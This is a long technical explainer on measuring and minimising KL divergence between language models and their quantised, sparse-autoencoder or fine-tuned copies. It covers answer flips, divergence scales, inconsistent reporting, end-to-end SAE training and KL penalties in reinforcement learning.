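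More recent papers vary in what they report. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives raw increases in loss. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses loss recovered relative to zero ablation, along with reconstruction error and the share of features that never activate. One of the paper's SAEs, for Qwen2.5-3B, stores 293 times fewer decoder values than a standard SAE and keeps 84 per cent of the standard SAE's loss recovered. If the standard SAE recovered 98 per cent and zero ablation raised the loss by 10 nats, the smaller SAE would add about 1.8 nats to the original model's loss.

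*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both loss recovered and a KL score, both scaled so that zero ablation scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. It computes the divergence with the modified model first, KL(q||p). On Gemma-2-2B, all the paper's SAEs except the Matryoshka ones recovered all of the loss or slightly more, but the KL scores were only about 0.96. If zero ablation caused a divergence of 10 nats, the missing 4 per cent would be 0.4 nats, a substantial change in behaviour. Rounding may account for some of the apparent full recovery, since a loss gap of 0.04 nats out of 10 would score 0.996, which rounds to 1. The paper concludes that the SAEs keep strictly to the original model's behaviour, but its KL scores don't support that.

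### Answers that flip while accuracy holds

Benchmark accuracy can hide changes in a model, much as the loss can. Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of quantising models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which kept the weights at 8 bits and the activations at 16, caused almost no flips. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20 to 40 per cent to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

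Gains and losses balance surprisingly well, given that a question with four options has three wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin in probability between the model's two most likely answers. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse a narrow margin. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Quantising it to 4 bits changed 5 per cent of its right answers and 13 per cent of its wrong ones.

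Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At those rates, the modified model would get three of the 60 wrong. It would also change about five of the original's 40 wrong answers, and perhaps two of them would become right. Accuracy would fall by one point, although five answers had switched between right and wrong.

The number of flips isn't guaranteed to be this small. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that equal overall accuracy doesn't ensure that individual answers stay the same. If two models both answer 70 per cent of questions correctly, for instance, anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of answers could flip between them.

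Whether flips matter to users is less clear. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part open-ended prompts. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.4 out of 10, and its quantised versions scored between 6.8 and 7.2. But some quantised versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could explain part of the larger model's decline. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the results may not be visibly worse.

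### How flips track KL divergence

Dutta and colleagues classify accuracy and loss as measures of capability, and flips and KL divergence as measures of distance from the original. The two distance measures agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the quantised models.

Later work has confirmed the basic finding. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Rababah and colleagues compared models with copies quantised to between 8 and 2 bits, and found that answers diverged at moderate levels of quantisation even when accuracy looked unchanged. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), Felicio ran a much larger test on 802 altered copies of 19 models. Felicio counts a flip whenever the most likely next token changes, whether or not either token is right.

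For a given model and text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, up to about 0.25 nats. The quadratic rule explains this, since the divergence grows with the square of a small logit change, while the gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to the change. Halving the number of flips therefore requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter of its value.

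The relation is much looser across different models and texts. By Felicio's figures, a divergence of 0.01 nats can mean that the top token changes at 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of positions. The range is wide mostly because KL divergence is an average over positions. In worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few positions account for most of the divergence, so the top token can change in fewer places. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly.

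Total variation avoids most of this problem. It nearly equalled the flip rate, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation. When Felicio compared pairs of altered copies across different original models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11 per cent of pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1 per cent. When both copies came from the same original and were measured on the same text, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in only 0.2 per cent of pairs. All the copies in the main study were compressed or had noise added, and Felicio warns against assuming the results carry over to fine-tuned models.

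### Distance from the original and quality

A low KL divergence does not guarantee good performance, just as a low loss does not guarantee similarity to the original model. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B after removing weights by different methods. Both had a divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one had lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other had gained 4.8.

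Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, explain how this can happen by splitting the change in a benchmark score into the number of questions that only the copy or only the original gets right, called flips, and the share of those flips that are improvements. On a test of 1,000 questions with 60 flips, the score stays the same if 30 are improvements and falls by 1.2 percentage points if 24 are.

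In tests of 28 quantised versions of one model and 41 of another, a higher KL divergence went with a lower average score over the full range (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In this range, KL divergence still tracked the number of flips but was little help in predicting whether the flips were improvements.

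The researchers chose the boundaries of this range partly because the correlation was not significant below them, which makes the contrast look sharper. A narrow range of scores also weakens any correlation. But they report a second analysis that selects versions by benchmark score instead, and 14 variants of the measure, including the change in loss, gave the same result. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, whose own quantised model was among those tested. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found a compatible pattern after adding noise to models. Accuracy stayed at its original level while the divergence was below 0.01 nats, then fell roughly linearly as the divergence increased.

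### When loss is the better measure

Loss is the better measure when competence matters and the altered model doesn't need to behave like the original. The earlier example of testing whether a model can work without some component is such a case. KL divergence would count every correction of the original's mistakes against the altered model. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough for a compressed model when its job closely resembles the benchmark.

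Loss also allows comparisons with models that are not copies of the original, which makes it possible to calculate pretraining compute recovered. But when a copy serves as a proxy for the original, even an improvement is a departure from the original's behavior. An SAE that made GPT-2 better at predicting text would add something that GPT-2 does not do, and a feature responsible for the improvement could mislead anyone trying to explain GPT-2. Some researchers train SAEs on KL divergence instead of loss, which removes the reward for such improvements.

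It is often useful to report both the KL divergence and the change in loss on the same text. If the change in loss is well below the KL divergence, the modification has corrected some of the original's errors on that text. In a fine-tuned copy, this suggests that training has taught the model something new about the text, in addition to the structural change the researcher wanted. If the two are about equal, the modification is more likely to have caused damage unrelated to those errors.

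## What counts as a small divergence

The quadratic rule and Pinsker's inequality translate a KL divergence into changes in probability, but a researcher can't use them to judge whether a change of that size is unusual. That requires comparing the divergence with those of other pairs of models, measured in the same way.

### A scale built from log-likelihoods

Kishino, Takase and colleagues made the broadest such comparison in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They estimated each divergence from the variance of log-probability differences across up to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of prose, code and other writing. The texts average 972 bytes, and the results are in bits per byte.

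Multiplying these figures by 0.693 (the nats in one bit) and by the number of bytes per token converts them to nats per token. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so one bit per byte is about 2.8 nats per token. The last column of the table assumes four bytes per token. At three, which is more realistic for code, its figures would be a quarter lower.

| Models compared | Median, bits per byte | Nats per token at four bytes per token |
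|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| Different random seeds, 410 million weights | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Different sizes of one model family | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.49 | 1.4 |
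| Two models of the same type | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Adjacent layers of one model | 3.0 | 8.3 |

The rows on checkpoints, seeds and sizes come from Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. For the last row, Kishino and colleagues applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations, as if the model ended there.

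Divergences vary widely around the medians. Across the 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the mean was 1.5 bits per byte, nearly four times the median. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, which introduced the method, lists the closest relatives of Llama 3 8B, including a re-upload of the same model at 0.000 bits per byte, one fine-tuned version at 0.010 and another at 0.33. How far fine-tuning moves a model evidently depends on the data and the length of training.

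### Direct measurements are far lower

Kishino and colleagues' figures for quantised models look much too high compared with exact ones. llama.cpp, a program for running quantised models on ordinary computers, has a documentation page, *Perplexity*, with divergences that its developers computed from the models' next-token distributions on Wikipedia text. The number in each quantisation format's name is roughly the number of bits per weight.

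| Format | Llama 2 7B, nats per token | Llama 3 8B, nats per token | Same top token, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| q6_K | 0.0021 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| q4_K_M | 0.013 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| q2_K | 0.109 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

After conversion, Kishino and colleagues' 8-bit median is about 900 times the value for Llama 3 8B, and their 4-bit median is more than 40 times. No plausible number of bytes per token could account for differences this large.

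The quantisation methods differ, which matters at 4 bits. Felicio, who also computed divergences directly, found a median of 0.108 nats and values of up to 0.75 when rounding weights to 4 bits by a simple method. At 8 bits, the method can hardly be the explanation. In the llama.cpp measurements, Llama 3 8B reached 1.2 nats only in the most extreme formats, with around 2 bits per weight. In those formats, its perplexity, the exponential of its loss, rose from 6.2 to between 14 and 25. Users would have noticed if common 8-bit copies were that badly damaged.

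Two of Kishino and colleagues' results also suggest that their estimate includes more than rounding error. First, going from 8 bits to 4 raised their median only from 0.44 to 0.49, while the llama.cpp figure for Llama 3 8B rose 23-fold. Second, quantisation shifted the log-probabilities of the 10,000 texts in a similar pattern across models. The average cosine similarity between these shifts was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.67 among nine models chosen without regard to family. Kishino and colleagues conclude that quantisation is a structured change, not random noise. But rounding errors in unrelated models should have little in common, so another shared cause, such as a few odd texts or a difference in how the software ran the two versions, seems at least as likely.

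Because the estimate is half a variance, it could turn a modest shared shift into a large divergence. If the differences at separate tokens are independent, the variance grows in proportion to a text's length, as the KL divergence does. But the variance from a shift that affects a whole text grows with the square of the length. The texts have about 243 tokens each, at four bytes per token. If the loss gap varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, this adds 243 × 0.1² / 2, or about 1.2 nats per token, which is the entire 8-bit figure. Computing both measures for the same quantised models would show whether this explanation is right.

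The checks in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* don't rule it out. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, a token-by-token variant of the estimate had a correlation of 0.89 with the exact divergence across texts. The correlation measures how well the variant ranks texts, and it would be just as high if every value were ten times too large. The paper notes that the variant tends to overestimate. It tested the whole-text estimate only against this variant, because the exact divergence over whole texts is too hard to compute. The method also assumes that both models are close to the texts' own distribution, which can't be true of two models 6 nats per token apart.

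The figure for random seeds is better supported. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports exact divergences between Pythia models of up to 410 million weights, also on text from the Pile. In its sample, tokens in the middle of the ranking had a divergence of about 0.41, or 0.29 nats if the logarithms were to base 2. Kishino and colleagues' converted value is 0.33. Pythia was a favourable case for their method, because its training data was the Pile and they had removed the 300 texts whose log-probabilities changed most erratically during training.

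Their scale is therefore useful for ranking kinds of change measured with the same estimator, but it is a bad standard for judging a divergence computed directly. A directly computed divergence of 0.4 nats per token is about as severe as storing Llama 3 8B at 2 bits per weight, according to the llama.cpp figures. A researcher who compared it with the 1.2 that their scale attributes to 8-bit quantisation would conclude that the change was mild.

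### Why figures from different papers often can't be compared

Summing KL divergence over tokens instead of averaging it can make a paper's figure hundreds of times larger. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted SAEs into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and reported KL divergences of about 350 to 400 for two older designs, and below 150 for a newer one and for their own. These figures are almost certainly not in nats per token, because the model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and even a copy that gave every token the same probability would be at most 11.8 nats (the natural logarithm of 128,000) from the original.

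Shi and colleagues don't say whether they summed or averaged over tokens, but their contexts were 512 tokens long. If the figures are sums over a context, they correspond to 0.7 to 0.8 nats per token for the older designs and less than 0.3 for the others, which is believable for an SAE. It is easy to produce such sums by accident, because the "batchmean" setting of PyTorch's KL function divides the total by the size of the first dimension, which is often the number of texts rather than the number of tokens.

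Papers also differ in how much of the vocabulary they include. Felicio used the original model's 64 most likely tokens and grouped all the others into one, which lowered the typical divergence by only 0.3 per cent. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares only the first token of each answer and applies the softmax to only the fine-tuned model's ten highest logits. If the original model gives these ten tokens 70 per cent of the probability and the fine-tuned model gives them 90 per cent, split in the same proportions, the ten-token divergence is zero, but the divergence over the whole vocabulary is at least 0.15 nats.

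The choice of test text can affect the measured divergence as much as the formula does. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by the independent tester localbench, reports higher divergences for q4_K_M than the 0.01 to 0.03 nats that others report, and attributes the difference to its test text. Most tests use Wikipedia text with contexts of around 2,000 tokens, while localbench used about 250,000 tokens of code, conversations, scientific questions, non-Latin scripts and long documents, with inputs of up to 30,000 tokens. Because localbench changed both the subject matter and the length, its results don't show how much each contributes.

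Two KL values in the same paper may be computed in different directions. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. It computes KL(base||trained) on the base model's answers and KL(trained||base) on the trained model's answers. Each choice is sensible because the average is weighted by the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. But if one value is larger, the cause may be the direction, the text or both.

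### Comparisons that give a value meaning

Researchers can largely avoid these problems by running the comparison themselves, with the same original model, text and code. They can choose among several comparisons, depending on what they want to learn.

For a copy whose weights have changed, the most informative comparison is usually with a fine-tuned control, such as the GPT-2 copy that Baroni and colleagues trained without removing anything. If the modified model is 0.10 nats from the original and the control is 0.09, most of the modified model's divergence probably comes from the extra training. Researchers should also measure the divergence between the two copies, because they could differ from the original by the same amount but in different ways. A fine-tuned control is unnecessary when the weights stay fixed, as they do when a researcher inserts an SAE or ablates a component.

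Comparing a model with one trained from another seed shows how much behaviour varies between runs of the same recipe. This is a lenient standard, because a proxy for a particular model should be much closer to it than a separately trained model would be. The standard also depends on model size. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike during the later part of training, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had been at random initialisation. Divergence also varied widely between tokens, from 0.01 to 2.9 in their sample. Few developers train a large model twice, so this comparison is mostly available for small ones.

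A quantised copy is much easier to use as a reference, and it is a practical one because many people accept a 4-bit copy as a substitute for the original. The copy should be of the model under study, because the same format changes some models more than others. In the same 4-bit format, the divergence for Llama 3 8B was 2.5 times that for Llama 2 7B, and in the 2-bit format it was four times as large. Llama 3 8B stored in two different 16-bit formats differed by 0.000025 nats, so a divergence near that value cannot be distinguished from numerical error.

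Full ablation provides a high divergence to compare against, but if it destroys the model, almost any replacement will look good in comparison, as with loss recovered. The comparison is more useful for a component that matters little. If removing an attention head causes a divergence of only 0.02 nats, a replacement with a divergence of 0.01 has lost a good part of what the head contributed, even though 0.01 looks small.

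### Random changes of the same size

A researcher can also test whether a change damages the model more than a random change of the same size would. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this for SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream. Gurnee replaced the activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the true activation, then measured the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions over two million tokens.

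The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap might have come from errors adding up across a text, since an SAE's errors at neighbouring tokens are related, unlike random ones. To test this, Gurnee changed the activation at a single token, and the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as a random point. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that shrinking the errors further might not make the predictions more faithful.

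The random points in this test were too easy a standard. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap and then changed the baseline. Gurnee's points lay in directions chosen uniformly, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random change is spread over hundreds of directions, most of which barely affect the later layers. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions at a time, which supports this explanation.

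Lee and Heimersheim built more realistic directions by taking the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. Earlier work had moved the current activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the current activation and so has an unusually large effect. The new directions avoid this subtraction. The SAE errors no longer stood out when compared with these directions. The KL divergences were nearly the same in the sixth layer, though they still differed in some other layers.

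Even this baseline may not be quite right. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by combining SAE features. The closest imitations matched the statistics of real activations but lacked the plateau around each real activation, a region in which small changes hardly affect the output.

Gurnee was probably right that the errors are systematic, although his ratios are no longer evidence for it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. But a predictable error can still cause a typical amount of divergence for its size.

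Matching a realistic random baseline is a modest achievement. An SAE that captured what the model uses would make its errors in directions that have little effect on the model's output, so its divergence should be clearly lower than the baseline's.

Felicio applied the same kind of test to weights, adding random noise to them and comparing its effects with those of compression. At a given KL divergence, every compression method shifted the gap between the two most likely tokens by 91.5 to 100.5 per cent as much as the noise did. By this measure, compression acts much like random noise. This is a reason for caution when using compression as a reference, because a structural change with the same average divergence may concentrate its effect on one kind of input.

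### No universal threshold

Direct measurements give rough reference points for models with several billion weights on ordinary English prose. A divergence of about 0.001 nats per token is typical of 8-bit storage, and 0.01 to 0.1 is typical of 4-bit storage, depending on the method. A divergence of 0.3 or more is comparable to that from 2-bit storage of Llama 3 8B, or from retraining a small model with a different random seed.

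None of these values works as a general pass mark. Nikolić and colleagues found that KL divergence no longer predicted benchmark scores in a range that ended at 0.064 nats for one model and 0.027 for the other. They describe both limits as specific to their models and text, not as rules for decisions. Felicio found a wide range of flip rates at a single divergence, which is another reason not to set one limit for all models and texts.

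A paper can still make its figure interpretable with a few details. At a minimum it should state:

- the direction, the unit, and whether the figure is a mean per token or a sum
- the text, the number of tokens, the context length, and whether the modified model was trained on similar text
- how much of the vocabulary the calculation covers, and at what numerical precision
- the change in loss on the same text
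- at least one reference value from the same set-up, which for a fine-tuned copy should be a control
- a high percentile as well as the mean, since an average can hide severe changes on rare inputs

The last item is worth including and takes almost no extra work. In the llama.cpp figures, for example, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B had a mean divergence of only 0.031 nats, but at one token in a thousand the probability of the correct token fell by at least 56 percentage points.

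## Training a modified model to match the original

If a modified model's predictions are too far from the original's, a researcher can train it to minimise the KL divergence between them. The researcher runs both models on the same text, as when only measuring the divergence, and keeps the original's weights frozen. The researcher then uses the gradients to adjust whichever parts are trainable, such as an inserted SAE, a small addition to the weights or an entire second model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's predictions.

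Ordinary language-model training uses the token that came next in the text as its target, so the gradient on the logits averages to q − d, where d is the text's next-token distribution, instead of q − p. In the earlier two-token example, KL training brings the modified model to the original's probabilities, (0.6, 0.4), while next-token training brings it to the text's, (0.7, 0.3). Next-token training would therefore change even an unmodified copy of the original, whose KL gradient is zero.

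The KL target is also less noisy, for the same reason that estimating the divergence takes less text than estimating the loss gap. However, using it requires researchers to run the original model as well as the modified one.

### Sparse autoencoders trained end to end

Researchers normally train an SAE to minimise the squared error of its reconstructions, with a constraint that keeps most features inactive. Squared error weights errors in every direction equally, although the output depends much more on some directions than on others. An SAE can therefore use features to represent variation that has little or no effect on the output.

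In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They inserted an SAE into the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2, froze GPT-2's weights, and minimised the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE, plus the usual sparsity penalty. With the same number of active features, these SAEs had a loss gap less than 45 per cent of a standard SAE's. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but standard SAEs did not noticeably improve when given more features or twice as much data.

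The table compares three of their SAEs, all inserted halfway through the model.

| Training target, besides sparsity | Active features per token | Features in use | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL alone needs the fewest active features, but it changes how the model computes its predictions. Activations at every later layer were much further from the original's than with the standard SAE, although the two SAEs had the same loss gap. Braun and colleagues suggest that a feature might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the original model does not use, or uses for something else. Two SAEs trained on KL alone from different random seeds also learned quite different features, while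 two standard SAEs learned similar ones, so matching the predictions was evidently not enough to determine a single set of features.

Their remedy, in the last row of the table, adds the squared difference between the modified and original activations at each layer after the SAE. This term skips the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still leave out whatever the later layers don't use. With this term, the errors in the later layers were almost the same as a standard SAE's, and the features were again similar across seeds. The number of active features needed for a given loss gap stayed about as low as with KL alone. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching intermediate activations may bring back some features that matter little to the output.

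They also consider Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a reasonable defence of the training target, but their experiment shows that the worry is justified, because the SAE trained on KL alone had a good KL score while its activations matched the original's less closely. Once researchers have trained on KL, a low KL on similar text is weak evidence of anything beyond similar predictions, and they need a check that was not part of the training. Errors at later layers provide such a check for the second SAE in the table, but not for the third, which was trained to reduce them.

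### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues instead froze a trained SAE and changed the language model around it, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-64 addition has about 98,000 trainable numbers, a sixth as many as the matrix itself. Chen and colleagues trained these additions to minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE and the original model without it.

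Training this way on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss gap for SAEs on Gemma 2 models, leaving gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. It reached a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training, although on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. The improvement was largest when several SAEs were inserted at once. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, one at every fourth layer, the training reduced the model's loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78.

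The change in loss varied considerably around the average, and the loss got worse on 37 per cent of tokens. Even a perfect repair would raise the loss on many tokens, because an SAE's errors sometimes raise the probability of the right token by luck, and restoring the original's predictions removes those gains. If the SAE causes a divergence of 0.1 nats and the resulting changes in log-probability are roughly normally distributed, undoing them completely would raise the loss on about 41 per cent of tokens. The 37 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the adapted model moved away from the original on those tokens. The KL divergence at each position would show whether it did.

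Chen and colleagues also checked whether their adapted model computes its predictions differently from the original, as the model with Braun and colleagues' first SAE did. Across 500,000 tokens, the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been before adaptation. One reason may be that the adaptation is simple. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

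On SAEBench, the adapted model did better on measures of whether features isolate single concepts. For example, its score on a test of how well one feature can identify a concept rose from 0.732 to 0.760. Its scores for absorption and for how easily a language model could explain the features were very slightly worse. The SAE was unchanged, so the gains came from changes in the activations it received or in the layers that process its output.

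### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the language model fixed and looked for a way to train the SAE on KL with less computation. End-to-end training roughly quadruples the computation because it runs the model twice and passes gradients back through it. Researchers also can't stop each run at the SAE's layer, or collect activations once and reuse them for several SAEs. Karvonen estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training could multiply the computation needed to collect activations by up to 48.

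Karvonen therefore trained on squared error for most of the run and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical run. The two quantities have very different sizes, with ratios of 50 to 1,000 in these experiments, so the method rescales the KL term on every batch:

fine-tuning loss = ½ (squared error + α × KL), where α = squared error / KL

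If the squared error is 100 and the divergence is 0.2, α is 500 and each term contributes 50. The total stays at 100, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first stage keeps the same relative weight in the second. α has to be held constant when computing gradients, since otherwise the KL would cancel out.

This short stage closed 20 to 50 per cent of the loss gap. On Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active features, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not fully converged. Using both terms worked better than using KL alone.

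Karvonen then combined the fine-tune with LoRA and with other small adapters, and found that the combinations improved results little more than one method alone. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE itself gave more than half the benefit. Together with Chen and colleagues' single-layer result, this suggests that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple flaw that any of these methods can correct. It also fits the earlier finding that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's error.

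It is less clear whether the corrected SAEs are more useful, because Karvonen's results on SAEBench were mixed. After correction, one older type of SAE was better at matching features to concepts and at changing one attribute of a thing without affecting others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Is it acceptable to change the weights?

Chen and colleagues accept that changing the model may not suit some interpretability work, which usually studies a frozen model. But they argue that their method gives a more faithful model if a researcher is going to insert an SAE anyway. Karvonen objects that many researchers want to analyse the original weights.

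Chen and colleagues are right that inserting an SAE already modifies the model before adaptation, and that adaptation brings both its predictions and its later activations closer to the original's. They acknowledge that they have not shown that adaptation leads to more faithful circuits.

Karvonen's objection matters less for findings about when a feature is active than for findings about what it causes. If the adapters come only after the SAE, everything before it is unchanged, so each feature is active on exactly the same text as in the original model. Findings about the feature's effects are less safe, because those effects pass through layers that have been trained to compensate for the SAE's errors. If the adapters are on every layer, even findings about when a feature is active need checking, since the SAE now receives different activations.

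There seems to be little reason to accept this complication for a single SAE. In Karvonen's tests, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the later ones. Fine-tuning the SAE also lets a researcher recover the original model by removing the SAE. Adapting the model makes more sense when several SAEs are in place at once and the unadapted model hardly works, as with the seven in Llama. Even then, the researcher should repeat any important intervention in the original model.

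### Bridges between sparse and dense models

The trainable part can also be a whole second model with a structure that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A sparse model trained from scratch is also not a copy of an existing model, so its circuits show how a model could do a task, which may not be how an existing dense model does it.

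To connect the two, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a series of bridges to an existing dense one. There is a bridge before every attention and feed-forward sublayer. Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates them back. The training loss has four parts:

- the usual next-token loss for the sparse model
- a normalised squared error for the bridges' translations in both directions
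- the KL divergence from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse one
- the same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one

The hybrid runs demand much more of the sparse model than matching the dense model's final predictions. At every sublayer, the sparse model has to produce a state from which the dense model could complete the computation, and it has to be able to continue from the dense model's state. This is similar to Olah's point about sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every step. The training still leaves the sparse model some freedom. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, so there are 256 possible combinations of dense and sparse sublayers, but the training covers only runs that switch once. The two models can also do different things within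 a sublayer. The next-token loss also rewards the sparse model for improving on the dense one, which conflicts with the KL terms.

The researchers tested the bridges by using the sparse model to predict how to change the dense one. In the sparse model's circuit for closing a string in Python, one channel records whether the opening quotation mark was single or double. They took the difference in that channel between the two cases, translated it through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when the string had begun with a double one. In a second test, they changed a channel that is active on lines that should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

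These tests are valuable because they were run on the dense model itself. A sparse model that merely imitated its predictions would have been little help there. But there were only two tests, the researchers picked the channels by hand, and they call the results preliminary. A successful change also shows only that the dense model uses the translated direction, possibly through a different circuit from the sparse model's. One proposal for larger models is to train a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals, which would take less computation than explaining everything.

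Work in 2026 has mostly concerned the sparse models rather than the bridges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of the reduction in circuit size and released code that can train bridges. Drori also found that the pruning method can extract circuits that work differently from the sparse model they came from. A conclusion about the dense model therefore requires both a good bridge and a circuit that is faithful to the sparse model.

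Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each of the original model's weight matrices by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, instead of using a second model. To replace a single matrix, they fit the product to the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, using less than 1 per cent of the data that rival methods needed to reach the same loss. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, the errors built up, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values on next-token loss.

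KL seems a better target for that last step, since the aim is to explain GPT-2, not to improve on it. Yan and colleagues mostly compare methods whose losses differ by at most 0.001 nats, but these methods may not be equally close to GPT-2. Still, training on KL does not guarantee a good fit. One rival method they tested, which splits weights into simple components, could not reach the required loss when trained on the model's output KL, but did when trained to reproduce the replaced matrix's outputs.

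### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the divergence as a restraint on training that has some other goal. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers added a KL penalty to keep this process stable and to discourage reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. They later noticed that it also reduced forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective as

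average reward − β × KL(modified||original)

where the divergence is over whole answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form. Each answer's probability under the original model is multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the original answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With β at 0.5, the ideal modified model is right 45 per cent of the time. With β at 0.05 it is almost always right, but the relative probabilities of the different right answers are still the original's.

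In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how far models move when there is no penalty. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from an outside source, improved the new skill but weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with almost no forgetting.

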